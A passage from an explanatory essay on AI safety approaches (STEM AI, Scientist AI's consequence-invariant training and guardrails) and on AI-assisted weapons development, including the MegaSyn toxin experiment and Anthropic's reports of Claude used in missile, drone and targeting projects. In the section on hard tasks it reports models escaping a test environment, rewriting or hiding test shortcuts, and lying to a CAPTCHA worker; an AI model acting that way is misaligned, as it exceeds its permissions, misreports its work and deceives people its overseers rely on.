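| General predictor built to have no goals | Learns from human text, but its training aims to explain the text, not continue it | No, by design | No; separate code handles them |

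### Models that know materials but not people

A surrogate model that predicts the drag of cars is trained only on shapes and simulation results, which contain no human behaviour to imitate. Its training score measures only the error in its predictions. It is hard to see how this training would give the model a goal about the world. But if a search uses such a model to find control software, the software may pursue a goal of its own.

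Such models are narrow, while the proposals in this area are for systems that would be good at science and engineering in general. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described one called "STEM AI" in a survey of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which show what a network is computing, to check that its computation involves nothing outside those problems. The model might become extremely capable without learning enough about people to trick them.

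In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the fullest case for building AI systems without models of people. They imagine an advanced system that designs public transport for a new city. Its makers test it on invented cities, then on stranger ones, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. The makers' trust in these designs should depend on whether the system has a model of human judgement. If it has none, a design that looks good probably is good, but otherwise the design may look good because the system has learned what people approve of.

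As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About 90% of the approved designs are then good. If the system learns what reviewers look for, and 60% of its bad designs start to pass, only about 61% of the approved designs are good. The reviewers are as careful as before, but the system has found their errors, just as a search can find the errors in a surrogate model.

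Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out models of people does not remove this problem. Makers who reject bad-looking results, adjust the system and try again are also selecting for designs that fool them. But they do this far less often than a system that optimises against a model of their judgement.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. If someone gets the sign of an objective wrong, a system that solves puzzles will solve them badly, but a system with a detailed model of what people value might pursue the opposite of those values. They write that a model that can predict people is "very close to human manipulation in design space". Because people plan, such a model may contain parts that plan too, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

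Yudkowsky describes a similar restriction in *Behaviorist genie*, a page on the website Arbital. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and a behaviourist genie must not model minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows. It could still understand materials and technology extremely well. Yudkowsky thought this was one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer without making it useless, though most other safety problems would remain.

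He outlines two ways to build one. The system could detect when a problem is turning into a question about minds and switch to an approved model, which requires a reliable test of what counts as modelling a mind. Alternatively, people could build it from algorithms they understand, prevent it from improving itself, and approve each new subject it takes up. This would need constant vigilance, because if the system proposed a new subject involving people every second, a person would have to check one every second.

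A great deal of engineering needs no knowledge of minds. This is true of the bracket and the glider wing, and of alloys, turbine blades, chip layouts and the physics of a fusion reactor. The stent has to work inside a person, but its design depends on physical properties such as the stiffness of the artery, not on psychology. Hubinger thought that AI for problems like protein folding and nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI.

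The difficulty begins when the requirements depend on what people do or want. A park bench has to hold people who stand on it, and a transit system has to go where people travel. An engineer can often translate such facts into physical terms, such as a load of 1,500 newtons on each seat. Kumar and Garrabrant think that people, or systems that do not model people, would have to do this translation for every task. This is slow, and written specifications tend to leave out things people care about, so developers prefer to let a language model work out what the user means. Even with the translation, some information about people would still reach the design system. For example, a bracket file that reserves space for a wrench is evidence that something with hands will tighten the bolt.

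Restricting what a model reasons about may also not be enough. Hubinger points out that a model that reasons only about its technical problems could still create another model that reasons about other things. A STEM AI that wrote control software would be doing roughly this. Developers would therefore have to prevent the model from running its own searches, or limit each search to the immediate task. He adds that STEM AI could not help with research on controlling AI, since that research involves people. It might speed up technological progress, including in AI, without making AI safer.

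A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's page makes two further objections. The commenter would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. The commenter also argues that if a system becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. The first objection has held up well. The model that designed the stent learned from human text, which also contains most of what people know about engineering. The second is weaker, because Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about reviewers applies to any search that can predict its judges and is rewarded for pleasing them, even if the system isn't badly flawed.

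### What hard tasks teach a language model

A leading language model is exposed to all three possible sources of goals, because it learns first from human text and then from rewards on increasingly long tasks. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that this training will produce systems with drives of their own. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines "wanting" by behaviour. By this definition, an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

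Soares (2023) argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that wanting, by which he means steering toward an outcome despite surprises, is closely tied to the ability to finish long tasks. He called this almost a tautology, because completing a large, new engineering project requires dealing with many surprises and returning to the goal each time.

The companion page *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* applies this to medicine. An AI might need only good intuitions about drugs to cure Alzheimer's disease, if a few simple drug discoveries are enough. Curing cancer is more likely to require a deep understanding of human biology. Yudkowsky and Soares think that curing ageing would require a system that persistently pursues the goal, decides what it needs to find out and runs its own experiments. They think that an AI able to solve harder problems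 will also have drive, and companies will keep pushing toward those problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a drive acquired in training may have the wrong target. Humans who sought hot meals and sharper axes left more descendants than those who lazed around, so evolution gave people a desire for hot meals rather than a single desire for descendants. The substitute worked until people became clever enough to invent birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce similar substitutes in AI systems. Even training a model only to predict text might not prevent it from acquiring drives. According to *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, predicting a complicated world probably requires internal parts that steer, if only to direct the model's attention to what matters.

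Their main evidence is a set of incidents with models from 2023 to 2025, which *Aren't AIs just tools?* collects:

- OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment during a computer-security exercise in order to fix a broken test. OpenAI had trained it to solve puzzles in general, not to hack.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly, or by changing the tests. Some users reported that it then hid the shortcuts in other files.
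- GPT-4 told a worker it had approached for help with a CAPTCHA, a test that separates people from programs, that it had a vision impairment. It had first reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot.

Newer systems behave similarly. Some agents edited the program that collected their changes or returned a stored model as their own design. But most of these cases show systems persisting at a task somebody had set, and a system can cheat at a test without having a drive. Layzell's evolutionary search, for example, exploited its score without having any goal about the world. Hiding the shortcuts is more worrying because it suggests that the model had some representation of what the user wanted and acted against it. But a goal of passing the tests would explain the hiding as well as any longer-lasting goal would.

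The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares accepts that a system must persist to finish hard tasks, but holds that the goal can come from outside the model. A language model can suggest the best way to reach a goal given what has gone wrong so far, and a scaffold can prompt it again after every setback. Together they pursue the goal through a long task. In the next session, the same model will pursue a different goal just as persistently. Proponents compare the model to an employee who thinks only about today's assignment while a manager handles the long-term plan.

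Defenders of Soares answered that such a system would be very safe but would still count as wanting things. Both sides can then accept that capable systems pursue goals, and disagree only about whether the goal is the one in the prompt. On this question, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the comparison with evolution. Critics prefer a comparison with selective breeding, in which breeders select animals for a purpose and can change course when the results are bad. Breeders have produced dogs that herd sheep fairly reliably, but neither comparison can show what training does to a language model.

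One commenter on Soares's essay accepted his argument for plans that have to survive surprises in the world, but doubted that it applied to design tasks. In the stent study, the surprises were simulation results. When longer legs left the stent too narrow, persisting meant trying another shape, which conflicted with nobody's interests. By contrast, the obstacles to curing ageing would include a shortage of laboratory time and money, regulators who want more evidence, and volunteers who say no. Training a system to get past failed simulations teaches it to keep revising a design, while rewarding it for getting past reviewers and budgets teaches it to persist when people stand in its way.

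Developers could therefore reduce the danger by choosing tasks whose obstacles are all technical. But a general model is trained on many kinds of task at once, and the same model that designs a stent may have learned to negotiate or run a business. Confining it to a design loop limits what it can do there but doesn't remove anything it learned elsewhere. The model also has a great deal of information about its reviewers, so Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about approval applies fully to it.

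### How Scientist AI would learn from people without imitating them

LawZero's Scientist AI takes a different approach from both. It would learn about everything, including people, but its training would give it no reason to prefer one future to another. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have not built the system, but in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* they specify the properties it would need and prove what would follow from them.

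The process starts by labelling the training data by source, which they call contextualisation. Each record is labelled as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a completed computation, or a proved statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a person or organisation said something at a certain time and place. One of their examples is the claim in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The system learns that the society said this, not that it is true. In engineering, a strength measured in a tensile test would be a factual observation, while a strength quoted in a supplier's brochure would be a communication act.

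The predictor then learns to explain these records. It takes a statement y and some context x and returns the probability that y is true. The target of its training is

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is a set of initial beliefs spread over a huge range of possible causal models of the world, D_n is the labelled dataset, and P_n is what those beliefs become after taking the data into account by the ordinary rules of probability. For every claim that somebody made, training must consider the truth of the claim as a possible explanation. If forty brochures and ten test reports mention the same strength, the simplest explanation is usually that the alloy has it. A sentence expressing a wish to avoid shutdown works the same way. It becomes evidence about the person who wrote it, while an ordinary language model would learn to write similar sentences.

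A component called the Explainer suggests which unobserved facts might be relevant to a question. The predictor assigns each of them a probability and combines them into an answer. To keep human goals out of the system, Bengio and colleagues would not start from an existing language model, although they think experiments that start from one could provide useful evidence.

A system that only assigns probabilities cannot design a bracket by itself. LawZero describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that evaluates them. For a bracket, the generator might be a topology optimiser, and the estimator would give the probability that each shape survives launch. A software scaffold would run this cycle, with the estimator replacing the evaluator in an ordinary design loop.

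Here too, a search can find the evaluator's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough training the predictor will rarely be confident when the correct probability does not justify it. Their claim covers the questions it is typically asked in use, and they accept that rare exceptions may remain. A search through a million candidates could well find some of these exceptions, however honest the predictor is, so engineers would still have to test the winning designs.

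The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a harmful event H, which the designers described in words. It measures this in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing a design would raise the chance of H from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. If the designers set the threshold at 2, the system withholds the design.

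Wentworth's garage inventor had no such check. His model answered only what he asked, whereas a guardrail checks for harm every time, and its designers can define harm broadly, for example as any design that leads to many deaths. The predictor would then have to work out that somebody could turn the generator into a bomb, which requires understanding what people might do with a design. The makers of STEM AI want to keep that knowledge out of the system.

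### Consequence-invariant training and the safety bound

The safety argument depends mostly on consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a model's deployed answers never influence how the model is adjusted. Bengio and colleagues apply this to everything that shapes the predictor: the score it trains on, the rule for changing its parameters, and the choice of which saved version to keep. The predictor is allowed to learn to predict the consequences of its own answers, but training must not favour it for answers that have good consequences, or even for answers that come true because people acted on them.

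Suppose a predictor estimates how long aircraft parts will last. If its developers kept whichever version had the fewest wrong forecasts after a year in use, they might keep one that forecast early failures, because airlines would replace those parts early and nobody could show that the forecasts were wrong. Under consequence-invariant training, the developers could add the year's results to the dataset for a later predictor as ordinary records, but they could not use them to choose which version of the current predictor to keep. Reinforcement learning on real-world results breaks this rule by definition.

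Bengio and colleagues also define the property as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should make no difference to training. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published forecast affects the odds. A system with a goal might steer the number toward +5 from both sides, but a predictor with this symmetry cannot, because any pull toward +5 must come with an equal pull toward −5. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image, so the definition does not exclude every kind of steering.

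The central result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H, compared with never answering, by more than a limit the designers have chosen. The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their training score, so that each band contains predictors that are about equally far from the target. At every step t of training,

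ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Here ν_t(dangerous) is the probability that the predictor at step t is dangerous. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is at most a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

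Within each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R_shell, and at step t it is at most C_bad times its starting value. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell.

The theorem needs two assumptions. A single finite C_bad must hold for every band and every step, and training must not reach predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start. The bound is only useful if C_bad and R_shell are also small enough, and most of the argument concerns why they should be. Consequence-invariant training gives reason to expect a modest C_bad, since nothing in the training signal points toward the dangerous predictors. The initial beliefs and the data must also be neutral, meaning that nobody has chosen them to bring about some result. The full safety case also assumes that a perfect predictor behind the guardrail would itself be safe. Checking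 answers one at a time does not establish this, because separate answers about a pump, a valve and a chemical reaction could each pass and together describe a dangerous plant.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users through 100 critical replies to each. The predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10^−20,000.

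The independence assumption does nearly all the work in that number. A neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so one faulty idea, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a million had that idea, R_shell would be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues say that the figures are only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Their more detailed version bounds the dangerous share of a band by

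exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ).

K measures how well the information available to training happens to single out dangerous predictors, K_μ how far random initialisation favours them, and N the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. The last term reduces the share. In that term, d is roughly the astronomically large number of questions the predictor can answer, and Ψ is the rate at which dangerous patterns become rarer as d grows. They expect the positive terms to depend only on the much smaller number of errors that the harm requires, but acknowledge that the last term can become very small if harmful errors barely affect the training score.

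Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Researchers could train many predictors and search the bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Low-error bands are especially hard to check because a randomly initialised network almost never answers well, so researchers would have few examples of what R_shell is supposed to count.

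Bengio and colleagues are clear about what their argument leaves out:

- It does not cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm.
- It does not cover agents that people build on top of the predictor, or several predictors that interact.
- Honest mistakes from too little data or computation are outside it, and so is the question of whether the data contain enough information to recognise a given danger.
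- It does not deal with adversarial questions, or with attackers who choose the training data to push the predictor toward harm.
- The designers have to describe the harmful event, and the theorem cannot tell them whether they have chosen the right one.

A predictor's answers may not reveal everything it represents internally, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer has to state its reasons in sentences, and the predictor has to give those sentences consistent probabilities, so a plausible but false explanation should make the predictions less accurate. This helps with anything the system can put into words, but Bengio and colleagues do not claim that it solves the problem for what the system cannot.

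### Whether it would work, and in time

The most basic objection is that nobody has shown this at scale. The paper lists requirements for labelling the data but gives no finished procedure, and its claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told podcast host Rob Wiblin that developers could keep most of their current methods and data, and change mainly the training objective and data format. LawZero had raised about US$35 million and hoped for hundreds of millions with government support, but training a system to compete with the leading models would cost billions.

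Bengio also thinks that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because its training aims at what is true. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, the leading companies would be investing heavily in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were so focused on competing with one another that they considered only small improvements to their existing method. He may be right, but then the companies best able to test the idea have little reason to do so.

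Wiblin pointed out that time is short and asked what LawZero could do in the coming months. Bengio then raised the possibility that Scientist AI will not come fast enough. He argued that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try when so much is uncertain about the alternatives. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it does not solve the timing problem. His more practical answer is to start with guardrails. A predictor that estimates whether an agent's next action would cause harm could be useful before anyone has trained one that can do science. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as one of the main uses, along with helping researchers form hypotheses.

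Another difficulty is that an answer can change what it predicts. Suppose a valve has a 40% chance of failing this year if nobody replaces it and 2% if somebody does, and the operators replace any valve with a predicted chance above 20%. If the system predicts more than 20%, the operators replace the valve and the chance falls to 2%. If it predicts 20% or less, they leave the valve alone and the chance stays at 40%, so no prediction can be correct. In other cases, such as forecasting whether a bank will fail, more than one answer may come true because the system gave it.

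Bengio and colleagues deal with this by treating a released answer as an action whose effects the predictor has to take into account. An answer q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

meaning that the predictor still gives y the probability q after considering the effect of releasing q. If several answers are consistent, the scaffold chooses between them by written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the one with less expected harm. If none is, it can pick the least inconsistent one. The parameters of the predictor do not change in response to what follows. This is a reasonable solution, but choosing the forecast that keeps the bank open is a decision about the world, and the scaffold makes it.

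Design tools avoid most of this difficulty because the stress in a bracket under a given load does not depend on anyone's prediction of it. But predictions about whether people will build the bracket, or how they will use it, affect what people do, and a guardrail has to make some of those predictions.

Some critics also argue that a system without agency cannot be a good scientist, because finding causes usually requires experiments. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold, rather than the predictor, can run simulations, search databases or direct a laboratory, and return the results as labelled data. They allow this as long as a tool call counts as successful for improving the current prediction, not for bringing about some result in the world.

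This reply keeps goals out of the predictor by having ordinary code take the actions. With a little more code, the scaffold becomes an agent. Bengio told Wiblin that one can ask an honest predictor for the probability that an action will both achieve the user's goal and meet a safety goal, then build a policy from the answers. This is Karnofsky's program from 2011 with a better predictor. Bengio believes the same kind of mathematics can extend the safety guarantee to such an agent. LawZero is working on this extension, but the paper published in July 2026 leaves it to future work.

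If that work succeeds, the system's goals would be in code that people can read, which is better than having them hidden among billions of parameters. But they would also be easy to change. Bengio accepts that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the system to preserve itself, and the guarantee would not protect against either.

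## Weapons designed with the help of AI

LawZero's safety argument does not cover people who deliberately use an honest system to cause harm. Whether the system has goals of its own makes little difference in such cases, because the user supplies the goal. The best-known demonstration of this misuse used a program much simpler than Scientist AI, and the people who ran it were preparing a conference talk.

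### A drug program with one sign reversed

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for drugs to treat rare diseases, to speak about how people might misuse AI in drug discovery. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health and had never considered the question. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to investigate it with the company's own software, MegaSyn.

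MegaSyn runs an ordinary design loop. It proposes molecules, and neural networks score each one by its predicted effects. In simplified form, the score is

score(x) = benefit(x) − w × toxicity(x),

where x is a molecule, benefit(x) its predicted effect on a disease, toxicity(x) its predicted harm to the patient, and w how heavily the harm counts. Urbina and Ekins in effect turned the minus into a plus. They also aimed the search at molecules resembling a notorious nerve agent, without giving the program its exact structure. This was close to their normal work, because some drugs for diseases such as Alzheimer's act on the same protein as the nerve agent, and the company had already used MegaSyn to look for them.

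The job took a little programming, public data, a 2015 Mac and less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. It produced 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent, other known chemical weapons and many new substances, some of which the program rated as more toxic than the nerve agent. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about this and decided not to narrow down the list, and nobody made any of the molecules. They published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 with two co-authors, leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

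MegaSyn is about as far from an agent as a useful program can be. It could only produce output, it worked in one narrow field, and its objective covered only molecules. People chose that objective and decided what to do with the resulting list. Only its search ran unsupervised, as with the bracket software.

### From a list of molecules to a weapon

The experiment, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, showed that a drug program can be redirected with very little effort, but it did not show how dangerous the new molecules were. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, argues that the hazard is how easily such a program can be redirected, whatever the particular molecules turn out to do.

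The known weapons on the list are good evidence that the search worked, because they are certainly lethal and the researchers had not entered the structure of the nerve agent they were imitating. The toxicity of the new molecules is more doubtful, because MegaSyn may have overrated them, as the surrogate overrated the impossible glider wing. The claim that some of them would be more toxic than the nerve agent is therefore the least certain part of the result.

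Even an accurate structure is only one step toward a weapon. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026), Campbell, Herington and White describe a series of barriers: choosing a method, designing the substance, obtaining materials and equipment, making it, purifying it, producing enough of it, and deploying it. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances at each step. For example, a group with an even chance at each of five steps has a 1 in 32 chance of completing them all. A program that made the design step certain would raise this to 1 in 16.

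A group that can copy a known weapon gains almost nothing from a design program, because design was hardly a barrier for it. Chris von Csefalvay's *A different shade of grey* (2022), a reply to Urbina and Ekins, makes roughly this argument, calling the spectre of AI-invented chemical weapons unreasonable when the world already has enough of them. The Aum Shinrikyo cult, which Campbell and colleagues give as an example of a group with moderate resources, attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a nerve agent that chemists had known for decades. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes repeatedly showed that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice".

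In a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, staff of the UN's disarmament office and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute were more pessimistic, arguing that nuclear technology and the life sciences require expertise and materials that are hard to get, while misusing AI may take only a few clicks. This is true of redirecting the software, but making a chemical weapon still requires the chemicals.

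Later work has focused less on inventing new poisons and more on the practical steps. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review of language models in chemistry, discusses tests of whether such models help people create biological threats. In these tests, the models supplied facts already available elsewhere, but they also improved troubleshooting and helped non-experts with practical know-how they would otherwise lack. The need for equipment, controlled materials and hands-on skill still limits misuse, but according to the review, these limits will probably weaken. Improvements at several steps multiply, so in the example with five even chances, raising three of them to 75% would make success more than three times as likely, a bigger effect than perfecting the design alone.

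The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban, asked a group of advisers to study the subject. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. It adds that the same tools could help inspectors anticipate threats that are not on their lists. The advisers pay particular attention to laboratories that run experiments automatically for remote users. If such a laboratory did the work, tracking who buys chemicals and equipment would give inspectors incomplete information.

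Campbell and colleagues found that leaving dangerous examples out of a specialised model's training data does not prevent it from extrapolating to the missing region. They tested this on a harmless property, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, by treating the highest values as if they were secret. Adding noise to the sensitive part of the data worked better, because it made the model's predictions there less accurate.

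### Four weapons projects that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides evidence of real use, drawn from activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of its cases resemble the MegaSyn experiment. One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of animal venoms and build a pipeline that optimised toxins. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also covered targets that cause paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic withheld the researchers' names and countries, and does not claim that either intended harm.

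Four cases involving conventional weapons are less ambiguous. According to Anthropic, people in all four used Claude to write software for hardware they already had and understood. Anthropic blocked some of the requests and banned the accounts once it identified them. Nearly everything public about these cases comes from Anthropic, which sees only the part of a project that passes through its models.

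**Northern Yemen.** A group was working on a guided rocket, a multistage ballistic missile and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic one. Anthropic did not name the group, but The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used its AI Claude chatbot* says the case likely involves the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. The group used the coding agent Claude Code in place of software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Together they produced software to steer and stabilise a flying vehicle, and ran a simulated flight.

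The group then fired a guided rocket in a field test. The test appears to have failed, because its members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working device, and the ballistic missile's range of over 2,000 kilometres was only a stated goal. However, the group had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software, so banning its accounts did not stop it from using the toolkit.

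**Russia.** A small team, probably freelancers with ties to a regional university, set out in May 2026 to build a swarm of drones that would crash into their targets. They used Claude Code to write and test software for coordinating the drones, steering them and deciding when to attack. They trained a separate image classifier on footage from the war in Ukraine. The onboard software could select targets, including people, and trigger a detonation without human approval.

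The team tested the system in simulation and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic reports no flights or attacks. The team claimed to have funding from Russian state bodies, including the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this and does not think the team was itself a state entity.

Someone whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defence manufacturer used Claude to work on a system for intercepting torpedoes. Claude drafted a specification for the software that aims and times the interception, a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, and a comparison with American systems based on public sources. The user had Claude criticise each draft of the proposal as a hostile expert would, then used the criticism in the next draft. Claude also wrote parts of the software and a plan for testing it.

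The documents were meant to win approval for certification and trials. Anthropic does not report that anyone gave this approval or built the system, and could not identify the organisation behind it. Claude was revising the proposal to make it more convincing to a reviewer, so the improved documents are little evidence of whether the weapon would work.

A defence researcher with links to Chinese military research institutions used Claude's chat, coding and agentic tools to build about 16 software modules, which went through 12 versions. The software estimated what an opponent's air-defence radars and missile batteries could detect, ranked them as targets and planned how to jam them. At one point the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

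This was a working program, but Anthropic does not describe anyone using it in an operation. It also does not say whether the program's calculations matched the performance of real radars, which a military would need to know before relying on it. The researcher had also connected the program to another AI model running on an internal network.

The cases reached different stages. Only the Yemen group is known to have launched anything, but it seems to have been the furthest from having the industry needed to produce its designs.

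### Can a model write the software alone?

The threat report describes what people did with Claude's help, but not how much Claude contributed. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests the software side separately. Models wrote flight software that had to make a simulated drone reach a vehicle, drop a payload near a target, or follow a route while its satellite positioning was unreliable.

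Each model worked alone in a sandbox, with a written brief, some standard programming libraries and no internet access. It wrote a program, launched the simulated drone, received the kind of data an engineer would collect from a test flight, edited the program and tried again. It had 12 launches per trial, or 15 in the payload task. Wind, starting position and other conditions varied between launches so that a model could not succeed by memorising one case, but every model faced the same set of conditions.

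The vehicle task had nine settings with five trials each, with 540 launches per model in total. The easiest setting had a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in the open. Others added movement, obstacles, camouflage, decoys or a vehicle that tried to get away. In the payload task, a flight succeeded if the second-closest of its three drops landed close to the target.

The table gives success rates in per cent for five models. Anthropic considers three of them to be near the frontier. Of these, Claude Opus 5 was generally available, while Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos Preview were open only to selected users. Claude Sonnet 5 is less capable. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it without the developer's supervision.

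| Model | Vehicle, easiest setting | Vehicle moving at road speed | Vehicle, all nine settings | Payload, still target | Payload, moving target | Payload, weaving target in gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80 | 47 | 20 | nearly 100 | 76 | 28 |
| Mythos Preview | 70 | 20 | 13 | 92 | 77 | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 53 | 17 | 10 | nearly 100 | 69 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 83 | 53 | almost 0 |
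| Sonnet 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.7 | 92 | low | almost 0 |

Opus 5 succeeded in 20% of launches on average, but in only 8% when the vehicle's drab colours blended into the scene. No other model succeeded at all in that setting, and none reliably solved the settings with camouflage, decoys or evasion. The rates count every launch, including early ones in which the model was still finding its mistakes, so the final version of a program may have performed better than its rate suggests.

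Opus 5 did better than the two Mythos models partly because it used its launches more carefully. It changed about 9% of its code between launches, compared with 25% for Mythos Preview. It was also the only model to write a small simulation of its own and check its program there before using a launch, which nobody had told it to do. Engineers use surrogate models in the same way to reduce the number of full tests they need.

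The developers of the navigation task held back five flights to score the finished program. With an accurate satellite signal, every model except Sonnet 5 typically brought the drone to within a metre or two of its destination. When the signal disappeared, the best model, Opus 5, got within five metres on about a third of its flights. Kimi K3's programs kept using false positions and ended more than 100 metres away. All the models did badly when the position error grew gradually, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

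Kimi K3 was far behind the leading Claude models at reaching vehicles, but it clearly beat Sonnet 5 on payloads for moving targets. Anthropic cannot ban users of an open-weight model, so a gap of this size provides limited protection, which will shrink as newer open-weight models are released.

### How much difference did the AI make?

Security researchers use "uplift" to mean the difference a tool makes to someone's ability to cause harm. Measuring it would mean comparing similar groups working with and without the tool. Nobody did this for the four weapons projects, and Anthropic says its drone tests do not measure uplift directly, so any assessment has to rely on the evidence available.

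The uplift from AI in the weapons cases seems to have been modest, because the people involved already had expertise and access to hardware. The title of *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), an analysis of the Yemen case by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, somewhat overstates what happened. The group avoided having to hire more software engineers, which helps where engineers are scarce, but without prior knowledge of rockets it would not have had a rocket to use the software in.

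Manufacturing is another limit. The Houthis say they can make weapons themselves, but the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, points out that they need imported components, from guidance systems down to wiring. One operation in July 2025 seized 750 tons of Iranian material, including missiles, engines and radar systems. Another 58 containers seized in October held about 2,500 tons of equipment for making drones. AI does not replace this equipment, but software is the one component of a guided weapon that cannot be intercepted at a port.

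The chain of barriers also applies here. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of getting everything physical that a guided rocket needs, and a 20% chance of writing software that works. Its overall chance of success is 2%. If a coding agent raises the chance for the software to 80%, the overall chance rises to 8%, which is four times as high but still means the group will probably fail. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore interpret the Yemen case quite differently if one focuses on the relative change and the other on the final probability.

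Material limits constrain states with large arms industries least. A defence manufacturer that writes specifications and test plans in a fraction of the time can probably turn the time saved into weapons more easily than the Yemen group can. The Chinese projects could therefore matter even though they consisted mostly of documents and planning software and seem less alarming than missiles in Yemen. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between giving small groups expertise they lacked and adding to the output of states that are short of analysts and engineers.

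Anthropic regards its drone results as a lower bound. The models had no internet access, no complete solutions to copy and no person to study the flight data with them. A motivated person would have all three, and Anthropic thinks a human partner could correct many of the weaker models' mistakes. This is a good argument about the software, because a model that can write a working flight program alone in 12 attempts can presumably do at least as well with help.

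The simulation is weaker evidence about weapons because it leaves out much of what could go wrong in the air. Its images are simpler than real ones, which makes some things easier for the software but often makes camouflage more effective than it would be in reality. The test also gave the program the vehicle's position in the first camera image, which a person or another system would otherwise have to find. The Yemen group ran its software in a simulated flight before the field test, but the field test still appears to have failed, possibly for reasons unrelated to the software.

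Anthropic mentions that some drones already in use have dedicated target-tracking equipment, which would remove the failure behind most of the poor scores. A real drone might therefore do considerably better than the simulated one. But a well-equipped user could also get the hardest part of the job from existing products, without a language model, which reduces the uplift. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say which matters more. The tests show that models can do a share of the engineering that used to require a trained specialist, and that stronger models can do more of it.

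### Would a less agentic AI have prevented these cases?

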